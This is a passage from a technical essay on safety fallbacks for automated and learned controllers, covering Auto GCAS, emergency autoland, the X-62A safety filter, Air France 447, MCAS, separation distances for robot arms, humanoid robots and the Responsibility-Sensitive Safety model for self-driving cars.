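2. *Do not impede the pilot.* It must not interrupt normal flying, including low flying.
3. *Prevent collisions.*

The FAA VAIL project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* explains why the system ranks preventing collisions below causing no harm itself and not interrupting the pilots. If the attitude sensors are faulty, a recovery could fly a healthy aircraft into the ground, so the system switches itself off. If it keeps interrupting the pilots, they will switch it off, and it will no longer protect anyone.

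The first priority reverses Bastani's rule that the base controller takes over when a safety check does not finish, because Auto GCAS leaves the pilot in control when its data may be unreliable. A fighter pilot is usually flying safely, so a missed intervention leaves the aircraft no worse off than it was before the system existed, while a false one could be fatal. An untested learned policy cannot be assumed to fly safely, so Bastani's rule makes sense for it. If the attitude sensors failed while such a policy was flying, neither the policy nor the base controller could be trusted, and the proof would not guarantee safety.

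Pilots also wanted a way to override the system. An override protects the crew against a false recovery, but it can also ruin a necessary one. In NLR's *Increasing implementation of Auto Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto-GCAS on civilian airliners)*, Skoog recalls that in tests even the slightest override in the wrong direction took the aircraft through its minimum altitude.

Auto GCAS also depends on other equipment. In January 2026 a Taiwanese F-16V that did not yet have the system crashed into the sea. A former instructor told NOWnews that nobody should blame the crash simply on the missing system, because Auto GCAS takes its data from the mission computer and cannot act if that computer fails (*F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？*, 2026). Taiwan's air force has said that a computer failure could have caused the crash (*F-16 collision avoidance upgrade to begin in July*, Taipei Times, 2026).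 The air force expects to have Auto GCAS on all its F-16Vs before the end of 2028.

### The record so far

Crashes of undamaged aircraft into the ground account for 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to the US Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The laboratory credits the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014 and estimates that it can prevent 98% of such crashes. Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, puts the total at 12 F-16s and 13 pilots in *Auto GCAS*. Neither organisation dates its count, and Lockheed Martin describes a 2020 installation as a future event, so the present total may be higher.

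Counting saves requires judgement, because someone has to decide whether the pilot would have recovered alone. Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet* reported that the Air Force Safety Center credited the software with three F-22 saves, while Lockheed Martin credited it with only one.

Before the system entered service, testers flew 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures, according to Air Combat Command. By the same reasoning as for the 300 clean runs earlier, this supports a failure rate below about one in 560 under the test conditions. That is far weaker than one failure in a billion flight hours, but recoveries don't need to meet that standard because the system acts only when a crash is otherwise nearly certain. Even if one recovery in a hundred failed, the system would save almost everyone. The one-in-a-billion standard matters for false recoveries,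 which endanger aircraft that were safe.

The US Navy also plans to install the system on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

### Slower aircraft and the rules for civil use

A light aeroplane needs less height to pull out of a dive than a faster aircraft, because the height lost grows with the square of the speed. At 60 m/s in a 30° dive, a gentle 2 g pull-up loses about 50 metres. But the aeroplane may climb at only 5 m/s, a slope of about 5°, so it cannot outclimb a mountainside. It can instead turn with a radius of about 370 metres at a 45° bank.

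The VAIL project's software therefore simulates three recoveries: a straight climb and a climbing turn to each side. It waits until all three are about to fail, then flies the last one that still works. As with the delivery robot's two base controllers, a state is recoverable if at least one recovery succeeds, and the proof still holds because the aircraft can continue the chosen recovery.

LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Certification Roadmap*, a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), work out how a manufacturer could certify such a system for small aeroplanes. They recommend sending the system's commands through an existing certified autopilot, which only moves the controls at normal rates. A software fault could then command a wrong manoeuvre but could not move the controls abruptly to their limits. The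 recovery would be weaker, however, because certified autopilots generally command less than 2 g.

They also accept that the system will occasionally create a danger where there was none, and propose to judge it by a *risk ratio*, the collision risk with the system divided by the risk without it. Regulators use the same measure for systems that prevent mid-air collisions. If 100 aircraft would have hit the ground without the system, and it saves 95 of them but causes one new crash, six aircraft still crash and the ratio is 0.06.

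One test aeroplane used software that NASA built based on ASTM F3269, an industry standard for run time assurance. The standard's 2021 edition describes how to bound complex functions that engineers cannot fully verify, using a design that resembles the Simplex architecture. The designer chooses the base controller and must show that it works for the aircraft. In 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours, the aeroplane avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents, but the flights also exposed critical deficiencies in the software.

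NASA's architecture goes beyond ground avoidance. NASA slides describe several monitors on a small drone, including one for forced landings, and rules for when protecting human life should come before protecting the vehicle. Those rules matter because the fallback that saves the drone may endanger people. For example, a drone that has lost power might be able to either glide over houses to a runway or come down in an empty field, where the landing would break it.

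### Emergency autoland

Emergency autoland goes further than a pull-up, which leaves the aircraft in the air. Garmin's system, which the FAA first certified in 2020 on a Piper M600, takes over when someone presses a button or when the pilot stops responding. It chooses a suitable runway within range, flies the approach, lands, brakes and shuts down the engine. This base controller can take many minutes to bring the aircraft to a standstill.

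In December 2025 the system landed a King Air near Denver after the cabin lost pressure. The two pilots were conscious and chose to leave it in control. Garmin described this as the system's first complete use in a real emergency. One success is little evidence of reliability, but it shows that the fallback can work outside tests.

Autoland's recoverable set also differs from that of the F-16 system. Autoland needs a long enough runway, enough fuel to reach it, and working engines and sensors. It also broadcasts automated radio messages and relies on air traffic controllers to clear the runway. LeClair and colleagues cite autoland as a precedent because regulators accepted less redundancy than usual for a system that acts when a fatal crash is otherwise likely.

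### Learned controllers in real aircraft

*Neural Network-based Control Systems with Application to Flight Control* (2026) recounts that from 2006 to 2008, NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project flew a piloted aircraft whose flight controller included a neural network that kept learning during flight. The base controller was *dynamic inversion*, which uses a model of the aircraft to calculate the control movements that produce a desired motion. The network corrected the base controller's errors. The project revealed unpredictable behaviour in unexpected flight and fault conditions. In 2009 NASA began a successor project that aimed for simpler adaptive controllers and thorough verification.

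The most direct test of a safety filter took place on the X-62A, a US Air Force F-16 modified for research. Singletary and colleagues used a return to level flight as the base controller and blended its commands with the pilot's. The weight of the base controller rises from 0 to 1 as the aircraft approaches the edge of the recoverable set, as in Rabiee and Hoagg's mixture. The filter requires only the remaining safety margin, not its derivatives, which take a lot of computation for a full aircraft model.

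In 14 scenarios over five flights, the filter kept the jet within limits on altitude, g-force and position, even though the pilot tried to break them. This is strong evidence that such a filter can work on a real fighter. However, the flights did not test the filter with a learned policy, and a pilot trying to break the limits may not find the same weak points as a neural network.

Learned agents have flown the X-62A. Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026) reports that an AI agent steering by infrared sensor data made 27 intercepts of a live T-38 over eight flights. In earlier AI tests on the X-62A, safety pilots on board could disengage the agent and fly the jet through its ordinary controls, so the base controller was a person. EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that in a parallel programme in April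 2026, the Air Force Test Pilot School tested improved rules that stop an autonomous agent from exceeding limits set by its users. *Air Force begins piloted flights, autonomy tests for modified F-16s* (Stassis, 2026) describes further F-16s that AI agents can fly.

A smaller experiment shows how a learned policy can reach a state outside its training. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) trained a small aircraft to intercept a target. Each simulated run ended at the interception, but in real flight the aircraft passed through its virtual target, kept flying, and in several runs manoeuvred aggressively to get the target back into view. A simple base controller, such as level circling, could take over at that point, but engineers would have to notice that the task had ended.

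### A learned correction for helicopter refuelling

Refuelling a helicopter from a tanker aircraft is hard to model because the air around both machines pushes the refuelling basket about. In *Safe residual reinforcement learning for helicopter aerial refueling* (2023), Jayarathne, Paternain and Mishra kept a model-based controller as the base and trained a network to correct it. The helicopter follows a weighted average of the two commands, as in Tian and colleagues' method, but here $\beta$ is the weight on the learned command. They limited the size of the learned command, and $\beta$ rises from as little as 0.1 early in the approach to as much as 0.9 near the basket, where the model is least accurate. In a detailed simulation of a Black Hawk, the average error at docking was 0.25 metres, 24% lower than with the model-based controller alone.

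Like the earlier budget of 0.01 collisions per run, their safety condition uses a small total to limit the chance of any violation, but it also has to allow for discounting. During training they require

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t\,\mathbf{1}(\text{unsafe at step } t)\Big] \le \delta\,\gamma^T.$$

Any run with a violation by step $T$ adds at least $\gamma^T$ to the sum. If such runs have probability $p$ and the expected sum stays within a budget of $\delta\,\gamma^T$, then $p\,\gamma^T \le \delta\,\gamma^T$, so $p \le \delta$. With ten steps a second, $\gamma = 0.99$, a 20-second manoeuvre and $\delta = 1\%$, the budget is only 0.0013, which is hard to verify from a modest number of runs.

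The training also used a simplified helicopter model, so the limit may not hold in the detailed simulation, let alone on a real helicopter. Jayarathne and colleagues argue that the system stays stable because the corrections are bounded, but this is less reassuring in the seconds before contact, when $\beta$ is 0.9 and the base controller has only a tenth of the weight. A separate fallback that makes the helicopter drop back from the tanker would be easier to trust.

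### Air France 447: a fallback nobody had verified

On 1 June 2009, ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed on an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris at 35,000 feet. The airspeed readings became inconsistent, and the autopilot disconnected. The flight computers also turned off the protection that normally keeps the pilots from stalling the aircraft. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled, and the crew did not regain control. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people aboard.

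The autopilot followed the principle of "do no harm" by stopping when it could no longer trust its data. It handed over in time, while the aircraft was still recoverable, in level flight with its engines running. The known procedure of holding a suitable nose angle and engine power until the readings returned would probably have been enough. The assumption that failed was that the base controller, in this case the crew, could recover from the state it received. French investigators found that the pilots had no training in handling the aircraft manually at high altitude or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there.

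The warnings made recovery harder. When the measured speed fell very low, the computers treated the readings as invalid and silenced the stall alarm. When a pilot then correctly lowered the nose, the speed rose and the alarm came back.

Human fallbacks may also get worse as automation improves. Walsh (2026), in *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents*, reports a US safety committee's warning that reliance on autopilots and declining hand-flying skills can contribute to fatal crashes in small aircraft. If the base controller is a person who rarely practises, a test at certification does not establish that they will remain a safe fallback.

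### MCAS: a protection that acted on a false reading

The Boeing 737 MAX had a function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down when the aircraft seemed to be flying at too steep an angle to the airflow. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time. On Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, the sensor it was using read about 20 degrees too high. MCAS moved the horizontal tail to force the nose down, the pilots countered it, and MCAS acted again a few seconds later. This happened more than twenty times before the aircraft dived into the sea. A false reading also set off MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people.

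Accurate sensing was the first premise to fail. A comparison with the second sensor would have exposed the fault, and the integrity checks in Auto GCAS are there to stop a recovery in such a case. But the proof also requires every base controller to end its manoeuvre in a safe state, and MCAS had no such end state. It pushed the nose down without checking how much height was left, and it could repeat the push indefinitely. If engineers had simulated that behaviour with the false reading, as Auto GCAS simulates its pull-up, the simulated aircraft would have hit the ground.

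Boeing had counted on the crew as a second fallback. It assumed pilots would promptly counter a false activation in normal flight, so it rated that failure "major" rather than catastrophic. On the evening before the Lion Air crash, another crew met the same fault on the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and landed safely, but the next crew did not find that remedy. LeClair and colleagues warn that a single "major" failure can easily become catastrophic without suitable alerts and procedures.

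The redesigned MCAS, which the FAA approved in November 2020, compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too steep, and the pilots can always overpower it with the control column.

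## Does the assumption hold for robots working near people?

The assumption holds best for an industrial robot arm on a fixed base. When its motors lose power, brakes lock the joints and the arm stops within a fraction of a second. Unlike an aircraft, it doesn't need airspeed, and unlike a car, it has no traffic behind it when it stops. The small safe set in the proof contains every position in which the arm stands still, and the arm can reach such a position from almost any operating state.

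Engineers can also verify the emergency stop. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), who work at Siemens, cite the company's reference design for one. In this design, the button and the safety computer together fail dangerously about six times in a billion hours, and two further switches cut the power.

A person can still walk into a stationary arm, so "safe" here means only that the arm has stopped by the time anyone touches it, or that it touches them gently.

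### The rules for industrial arms

ISO 10218 is the international safety standard for industrial robots. Part 1 covers the robot and Part 2 the workplace around it. The 2011 edition did not deal with robots that share space with people, so in 2016 the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) added a technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, with limits on force, pressure and speed. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., 2026) compares these documents with the 2025 edition, which incorporates part of the specification. The formula for the distance between robot and person is now in an annex that manufacturers must follow if they claim to comply.

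The simplest protection is a *protective stop*, in which a light curtain or scanner detects a person entering the robot's area and the robot stops. In *speed and separation monitoring*, the robot may keep moving while someone is nearby, but only as fast as the distance allows. *Power and force limiting* permits contact and restricts how hard it can be.

The standard is for workplaces. According to ISO (2025), Part 2 does not apply to medical robots, service robots that the public can reach, or the hazards of an arm's movement on a mobile platform. It therefore does not cover a mobile robot that brings someone a glass of water at home.

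### The separation distance

The minimum distance, as *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* gives it from ISO/TS 15066, is

$$S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.$$

$S_h$ is how far the person moves before the robot has stopped, $S_r$ is how far the robot moves before it reacts, and $S_s$ is how far it moves while braking. $C$ allows for a hand reaching in before the sensor detects it, and $Z_d$ and $Z_r$ allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

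Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s while the arm moves towards them at 1 m/s. The system takes 0.1 seconds to react and the arm 0.3 seconds to stop, and the last three terms add up to 0.3 metres. The person covers 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres. The arm covers 0.10 metres before it reacts and 0.15 metres while slowing at a constant rate. The total is 1.19 metres, more than half from the person's movement.

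A slower arm needs less room. With the same braking strength, about 3.3 m/s², the distances are as follows:

| Speed of the arm towards the person | Distance required |
|---|---|
| 2 m/s | 2.22 m |
| 1 m/s | 1.19 m |
| 0.5 m/s | 0.79 m |
| 0.25 m/s | 0.61 m |
| Barely moving | 0.46 m |

*Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) turns the formula round to get the highest speed allowed at a given distance $S$. With $v_h$ for the person's speed, $a_s$ for the arm's braking, $T_r$ for the reaction time and all the margins in $C$, this is

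$$v_{\max} = \sqrt{v_h^2 + (a_s T_r)^2 + 2a_s(S-C)} - a_s T_r - v_h.$$

At 0.8 metres, the formula allows the arm in the example to move at 0.52 m/s. Some cells use a simpler rule. In *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026), a laser scanner monitors an inner protective field, where the robot must stop, and an outer warning field, where its permitted speed increases linearly with distance. If the fields ended at 0.46 and 1.19 metres, this rule would allow 0.47 m/s at 0.8 metres, which is slightly more cautious than the formula.

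### What can make the distance too short

As with the forecasts of other drivers, the guarantee holds only if the person's behaviour stays within an assumed limit. Someone running at 3 m/s from 1.19 metres away would reach the arm while it was still moving at about 0.28 m/s, even with a perfect sensor.

Designers sometimes choose a lower limit for the person's speed. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes 0.8 m/s because the workspace is small. With its figures for a UR5, a common light arm, moving at 0.3 m/s, the distance is about 0.35 metres, compared with about 0.53 metres if the person moves at 1.6 m/s. *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026) builds the distance into a barrier function that predicts the closest approach while the robot stops. It assumes that the person's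 acceleration stays constant during the stop and relies on the margin $C$ to cover jerky movements.

A heavier load, worn parts or a dirty sensor could also change the robot's reaction time, braking or sensing error. In a worked example in *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026), the reaction takes 60 milliseconds longer, braking weakens to 1.2 m/s² and the sensing error grows by 0.1 metres. The required distance then rises from about 1.90 to 2.86 metres, with 0.70 metres of the increase due to the weaker braking. A person standing 2 metres away, previously far enough from the robot, is now 0.86 metres too close.

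Neural networks that detect people add to the reaction time. *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* notes that the calculation must use their worst-case running time, not the average. In the example, each extra tenth of a second adds 0.26 metres.

### What the distance leaves to a learned policy

In a shared workspace, the formula sets a speed limit that changes with the person's position, and the filter slows or stops the arm whenever the learned policy commands a higher speed. The limit applies only to movement towards the person, so a policy can learn to work quickly by choosing paths away from people. It cannot learn to work right beside someone's hand, because with these numbers the arm has to stand still at any distance below 0.46 metres.

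The added production time can be modest. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) surrounds each link of the arm with a sphere whose radius comes from the separation formula. The computer updates the spheres ten times a second, so they grow when the arm speeds up. Production took 11% longer than without any interventions, but less time than with a conventional rule that slows the robot according to distance.

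For closer work, engineers can use power and force limiting, which treats the body part as a spring. If $F_{\max}$ is the highest permitted force, $k$ the stiffness, and $m_r$ and $m_h$ the moving masses of the robot and the body part, the speed limit is

$$v_{\max} = \frac{F_{\max}}{\sqrt{\mu k}}, \qquad \frac{1}{\mu} = \frac{1}{m_r}+\frac{1}{m_h}.$$

Suppose a hand weighs 0.6 kg, has a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre and may be subjected to a force of at most 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kg. An arm with a moving mass of 3 kg may touch it at up to 0.72 m/s. At that speed, separation monitoring would require almost a metre between the arm and the person. But if the hand is lying on a table, it cannot move away, so its mass drops out of the formula for the speed limit, and the limit falls to 0.30 m/s.

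### A learned policy over a failsafe stop

*Reducing Safety Interventions in Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Thumm, Pelat and Althoff, 2023) backs up a learned policy with a stopping controller. The policy moves a six-joint arm to a target near a person. At every time step, a filter applies model predictive shielding, but tests the arm's stop against every place the person could reach before the arm stops, rather than against a single forecast of the person's motion.

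The arm stayed safe, but the stopping controller often interrupted it, intervening on up to 7.5% of the policy's actions early in training and 2.5% after training. Each attempt to reach a target had at most 400 actions, so a 2.5% rate amounts to up to ten interruptions per attempt.

Thumm and colleagues reduced interventions by checking each action over its whole duration before the arm begins it. If the action might trigger a stop, the computer either draws random alternatives until one passes or moves the arm's goal to a nearby point that the arm can reach safely. Both methods cut interventions to about 0.25%. Random replacement did not reduce performance, and moving the goal reduced it slightly. A standard method that trains the policy to keep interventions below a limit failed to learn the task. In a simpler navigation task, a penalty of 0.01 per intervention changed nothing, while a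 penalty of 0.1 made the learner avoid interventions but perform worse on the task.

The person in the simulation was a recording that started at random points and never reacted to the robot. The 0.25% figure depends on this recording, and people who behave differently could trigger more stops, but the safety guarantee covers every movement within the filter's assumed limits. The team also ran the policies on a real arm and describes smoother movement with fewer stops, but gives no figures. The policy always ran with the filter, so the results do not show how it would behave without one.

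### Learning without a fallback

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2022) used no stopping controller in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Dynamic High-Dimensional Robotic Tasks*. They write each constraint as $c(q) \le 0$, where $q$ is the robot's position, and add a variable $\mu$ for the remaining margin, so that $c(q)+\mu=0$. The combinations of $q$ and $\mu$ that satisfy this equation form a surface, the *constraint manifold*, and the learner chooses only movements along it. As $\mu$ shrinks, the permitted movement towards the limit shrinks too, much as in the earlier barrier filter.

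A two-armed TIAGo++ robot had to carry a cup upright to a target while a person used the same table. A neural network estimated the distance to the person's body. During two million steps of simulated training, the robot collided about nine times on average, so the method did not satisfy the constraint at every instant. The finished policy then controlled the real robot in 25 trials with a real person and with sugar in the cup instead of water. The robot succeeded in 96% of the trials and never touched the person.

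This is encouraging but thin evidence, since a robot with a 10% chance of hitting someone in each trial would still get through all 25 without a collision about 7% of the time. The team told participants to ignore the robot and look at their phones, which reasonably tests an inattentive colleague but not someone who lunges or reaches back. The setup also relied on motion-capture cameras to track the person's body, and few kitchens have them. The closest approach averaged 0.185 metres, well inside the 0.46 metres at which the arm in the earlier example has to stand still.

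Without a fallback, the robot has to get out of the way, and that may be impossible. Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold*, tested a simulated robot among moving obstacles, using a simple hand-written policy. With ten obstacles that moved in fixed patterns, it reached its target without a collision in these shares of 1,000 runs:

| Top speed of the obstacles, relative to the robot's | Exact obstacle speeds known | Speeds estimated from noisy positions |
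|---|---|---|
| Half | 100% | 93% |
| Equal | 90% | 64% |
| One and a half times | 87% | 58% |

Collisions happened when the obstacles were faster than the robot, or when several closed in and no action satisfied every constraint. A person walking at 1.6 m/s is faster than an arm limited to 1 m/s. A stopping controller avoids this problem because the arm only has to be still by the time the person reaches it.

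The method can help where people keep clear of the robot. In the same work, a real robot arm practised air hockey for 3,000 episodes, about 24 hours. Its scoring rate rose from 12% to 71%, and violations of its movement limits stayed close to zero.

### ContactRL: touching a hand on purpose

In some tasks the robot has to touch the person. In *ContactRL*, Mulkana, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained a small UR3e arm to pick objects such as screws from an open palm. The force on the hand was supposed to stay below 50 newtons, so the reward included points for gentle contact and a penalty for exceeding the limit.

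The results depended heavily on the reward design. A policy rewarded only for reaching the object exceeded 50 newtons in 52% of simulated episodes. Adding the force term cut that to 13%. A stronger force term, with further terms for smooth movement and for slowing down near the hand, cut it to 0.2%, and the policy succeeded in 87.7% of episodes (87.2% in the detailed results). One of the two standard constrained methods tested also exceeded 50 newtons in 0.2% of episodes, but it succeeded in only 55.6%. The simulation modeled the hand as a flat plate, placed at random for each episode.

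The 0.2% came from the policy alone. For tests with people, Mulkana and colleagues added a filter that never stops the arm but keeps its kinetic energy below 0.30 joules, which limits its speed to about 0.8 m/s for a moving mass of 0.93 kg. In 360 handovers with twelve people, the force always stayed below 10 newtons, and it stayed below 7 newtons in 95% of the trials.

Mulkana and colleagues argue that the energy limit guarantees a contact force below 50 newtons, but the force depends on how stiff the contact is. If the hand in the earlier example lay on a table and absorbed all 0.30 joules, the force would reach about 210 newtons. The policy usually brings the arm in slowly, which probably kept forces low in the trials more than the filter did. The participants also helped, because the team had told them to be careful. Some moved their hands to complete the pickup because the arm was imprecise.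 It missed its target by more than a centimetre in half of a separate set of reaching tests.

### When a stopped arm is dangerous

Brakes make stopping a good base controller for an arm, but if the arm has pressed a hand against a table, they also hold the hand in place. At a stiffness of 75 newtons per millimetre, an arm that stops 2 millimetres too late keeps pressing with 150 newtons until someone frees the hand. A better fallback would move the arm back along the path it has just taken. Releasing the brakes instead could let the arm sag onto the hand.

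Stopping can be unsafe when a robot is holding something. As with the glass in the first section, a stop that also cuts the gripper's power can make the robot drop its load, perhaps onto someone's feet. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, argues that engineers need to define approved exit states for robots, so that withdrawing permission to act triggers the right response. A robot carrying hot water, for example, may need to set the cup down first.

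When a task involves touch, stopping can prevent the robot from finishing it or make the situation worse. A filter that freezes the robot's arm near a person's hand would prevent every handover in the ContactRL trials. A robot that helps someone dress could leave their arm caught in a sleeve if it froze halfway. For these tasks, the constraint has to limit force, and the fallback has to be a gentle withdrawal that engineers verify for each stage.

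Thumm and colleagues encountered an abstract version of this problem in the same study. In one navigation task, the robot had to press the correct button among several, and a correct button could become a wrong one the moment the robot touched it. A robot that had stopped on the button then violated the constraint without moving, so they left the button rule out of the filter. The filtered robots pressed wrong buttons.

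### Robots that fall when the power goes off

A two-legged humanoid robot stays upright only because its computer constantly corrects its balance. If a safety switch cuts the power, the robot falls. Ding and colleagues call this the *fail-passive gap*, because the usual machinery standards assume that a machine without power is harmless. The safe state for a humanoid is standing still under active control, so the base controller has to keep working as long as anyone is near.

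If the centre of mass of an 80 kg robot drops by 0.7 metres, the fall releases about 550 joules, more than 1,800 times the energy limit in the ContactRL trials. A robot in mid-step also cannot stop immediately, because it has to put its foot down first. If finishing the step and settling took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3, the separation distance in the example would grow from 1.19 to 2.24 metres, not counting the area the robot could fall on.

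Ding and colleagues built a 3 by 1.5 metre cell in which a Unitree G1 humanoid picks up a small cube. A light curtain guards the open side. If someone breaks the beam, a certified safety computer sends a wireless stop command, and the robot goes into a balanced stand until an operator resets it. It also stands still if the connection fails.

Ding and colleagues could assess everything up to the command with established methods, but not the robot's response, which relies on the maker's balancing policy and an onboard computer without a safety rating. Nobody has a failure rate for that part comparable to the six dangerous failures per billion hours in the reference design for the emergency stop. They also describe earlier work on a neural network that predicts whether a humanoid can still stop safely and triggers a fallback before it loses that ability. The network in effect learns an estimate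 of the recoverable set, and it gives a probability, not a guarantee.

Manufacturers have found partial answers. Mint's *The quest to make humanoid robots safe enough for humans* reports that Neura Robotics designed its 176-pound (80 kg) humanoid to collapse onto itself if it cannot recover its balance. Dexmate uses a heavy wheeled base instead of legs. Agility's robots work in an auto-parts factory inside a Plexiglas cage, so safety depends on keeping people out. The makers say they know of no one seriously hurt by a humanoid.

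Even a fallen robot may not be in a safe state. Mint's *All alone with a robot* (2026), an opinion column, describes a humanoid that lost its remote connection during a demonstration in Beijing, collapsed on its back and kept thrashing. Staff had to pin it down to switch it off.

### The missing standard

No published ISO safety standard covers industrial robots that must balance. BSI, the British standards body, explains in the proposal for a new standard that the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not cover the risks of a robot moving around, and ISO 13482, for service robots, does not cover industrial settings.

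The new standard, ISO 25785-1, was a committee draft in June 2026. It covers robots with legs or wheels that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. The draft applies to workplaces closed to the public. It excludes homes and robots whose speed and direction only a human operator controls. A second part will cover how companies install and use these robots. ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화* (2026) reports that more than 120 experts from 17 countries are working on the standard and aim to publish it around May 2028.

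A revision of ISO 13482, which covers physical contact between service robots and people, had reached its final ISO draft by June 2026. *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026) describes a newly published international standard for testing legged robots on stairs, slopes and obstacles. The tests measure how well the robots move, which is useful for judging a balancing controller but does not show whether a robot can safely stop beside a person.

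Manufacturers are building humanoid robots without waiting for the safety standard. China made more than 40,000 in the first half of 2026 and expects to make over 100,000 in the full year, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). The mandatory Chinese standard that the article describes concerns privacy, emotional dependence and accountability.

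## Does the assumption hold for self-driving cars?

The assumption holds quite well for collisions that the car itself would cause, but much less well for the people around a car that has stopped. Engineers use two base controllers on roads. The first is braking, and while driving the car keeps far enough from other vehicles that braking can prevent a collision. The second brings the car to a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stopped state, when it cannot continue its trip. Unlike an aircraft in flight, a car can stop, but it usually stops on a road that other people are using.

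### How far to stay behind the car in front

In the earlier example, the car needed its whole braking distance to avoid hitting the stationary obstacle. It needs less distance behind a moving car, because the car in front also takes some distance to stop.

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, calculated how much less. They work at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, and call their model Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). It assumes the worst reasonable case. The front car, at speed $v_f$, suddenly brakes at up to $b_{\max}$. The rear car, at speed $v_r$, accelerates at $a$ during its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at $b_{\min}$ or harder until it stops. The safe distance is

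$$d_{\min} = \left[v_r\rho + \tfrac12 a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r+\rho a)^2}{2b_{\min}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_{\max}}\right]_+ ,$$

where the brackets with the plus sign mean that a negative result counts as zero.

Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h) and the front car can brake at 8 m/s². The rear car takes 0.5 seconds to respond, during which it might accelerate at 2 m/s², and then brakes at 4 m/s². It covers 15.25 metres before it starts braking. By then it is travelling at 31 m/s and needs another 120.1 metres to stop, while the front car stops in 56.3 metres. The safe distance is therefore about 79 metres, compared with 60 metres for the two-second gap that many drivers learn.

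The answer depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 79 m |
| The front car can brake at only 6 m/s² | 60 m |
| The front car can brake at 10 m/s² | 90 m |
| The rear car brakes at 6 m/s² or harder | 39 m |
| The response takes 1 second | 103 m |
| The front car could stop instantly | 135 m |

The rear car cannot know how hard the front car can brake. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that with an unlimited $b_{\max}$, the formula treats every car ahead as stationary, which makes normal traffic impossible. They want regulators to set these numbers, because the numbers determine what a driver may assume about others.

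The assumption fails when the front car runs into a stationary lorry, because the crash stops it faster than any brakes could. From 79 metres behind, the rear car would hit the front car at about 21 m/s if it braked at only 4 m/s², but would stop with about 4 metres to spare if it braked at 8 m/s².

### The proof and what it leaves out

In RSS, a situation is *dangerous* when the gap is shorter than the safe distance. The car must then make a *proper response*. It may not accelerate faster than $a$ during the response time, and afterwards it must brake at $b_{\min}$ or harder for as long as the situation is dangerous. If it has stopped, it must not start again until the gap is safe.

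The proof uses induction, like the one for safety filters. A collision from behind can happen only after the situation has become dangerous. The gap was safe just before that moment, so the proper response keeps the cars apart until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reproduced the result for travel along a lane with a theorem prover, a program that checks proofs, and also proved that the rule is optimal.

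When there are many cars around, the computer calculates a separate upper limit on acceleration for each one and obeys the lowest. This works because no rule ever requires the car to speed up. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring a car to accelerate a little when another approaches fast from behind, but rejected the idea because the car might also have to brake for the one in front. The following-distance rule therefore makes the rear car responsible for keeping a safe gap.

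### Not causing a collision

A car surrounded by others on a busy motorway may be unable to avoid a crash if one of them swerves into it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observe that the only way to rule this out is to leave the car parked. They therefore require only that the car never be part of the cause of an accident and that it make up for other drivers' reasonable mistakes. They turn the "duty of care" in civil law into mathematical rules, which forbid, for example, cutting in recklessly and insisting on the right of way. If every driver followed these rules, there would be no crashes.

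When the example car met another coming towards it at 10 m/s, no gap was long enough unless the other driver braked. RSS assumes that both drivers brake. If the example car brakes from 20 m/s at 6 m/s² and the other car brakes at 8 m/s², a gap of 39.6 metres is enough, ignoring response times. If the other driver is asleep, the cars still collide, even though the self-driving car has done what RSS requires.

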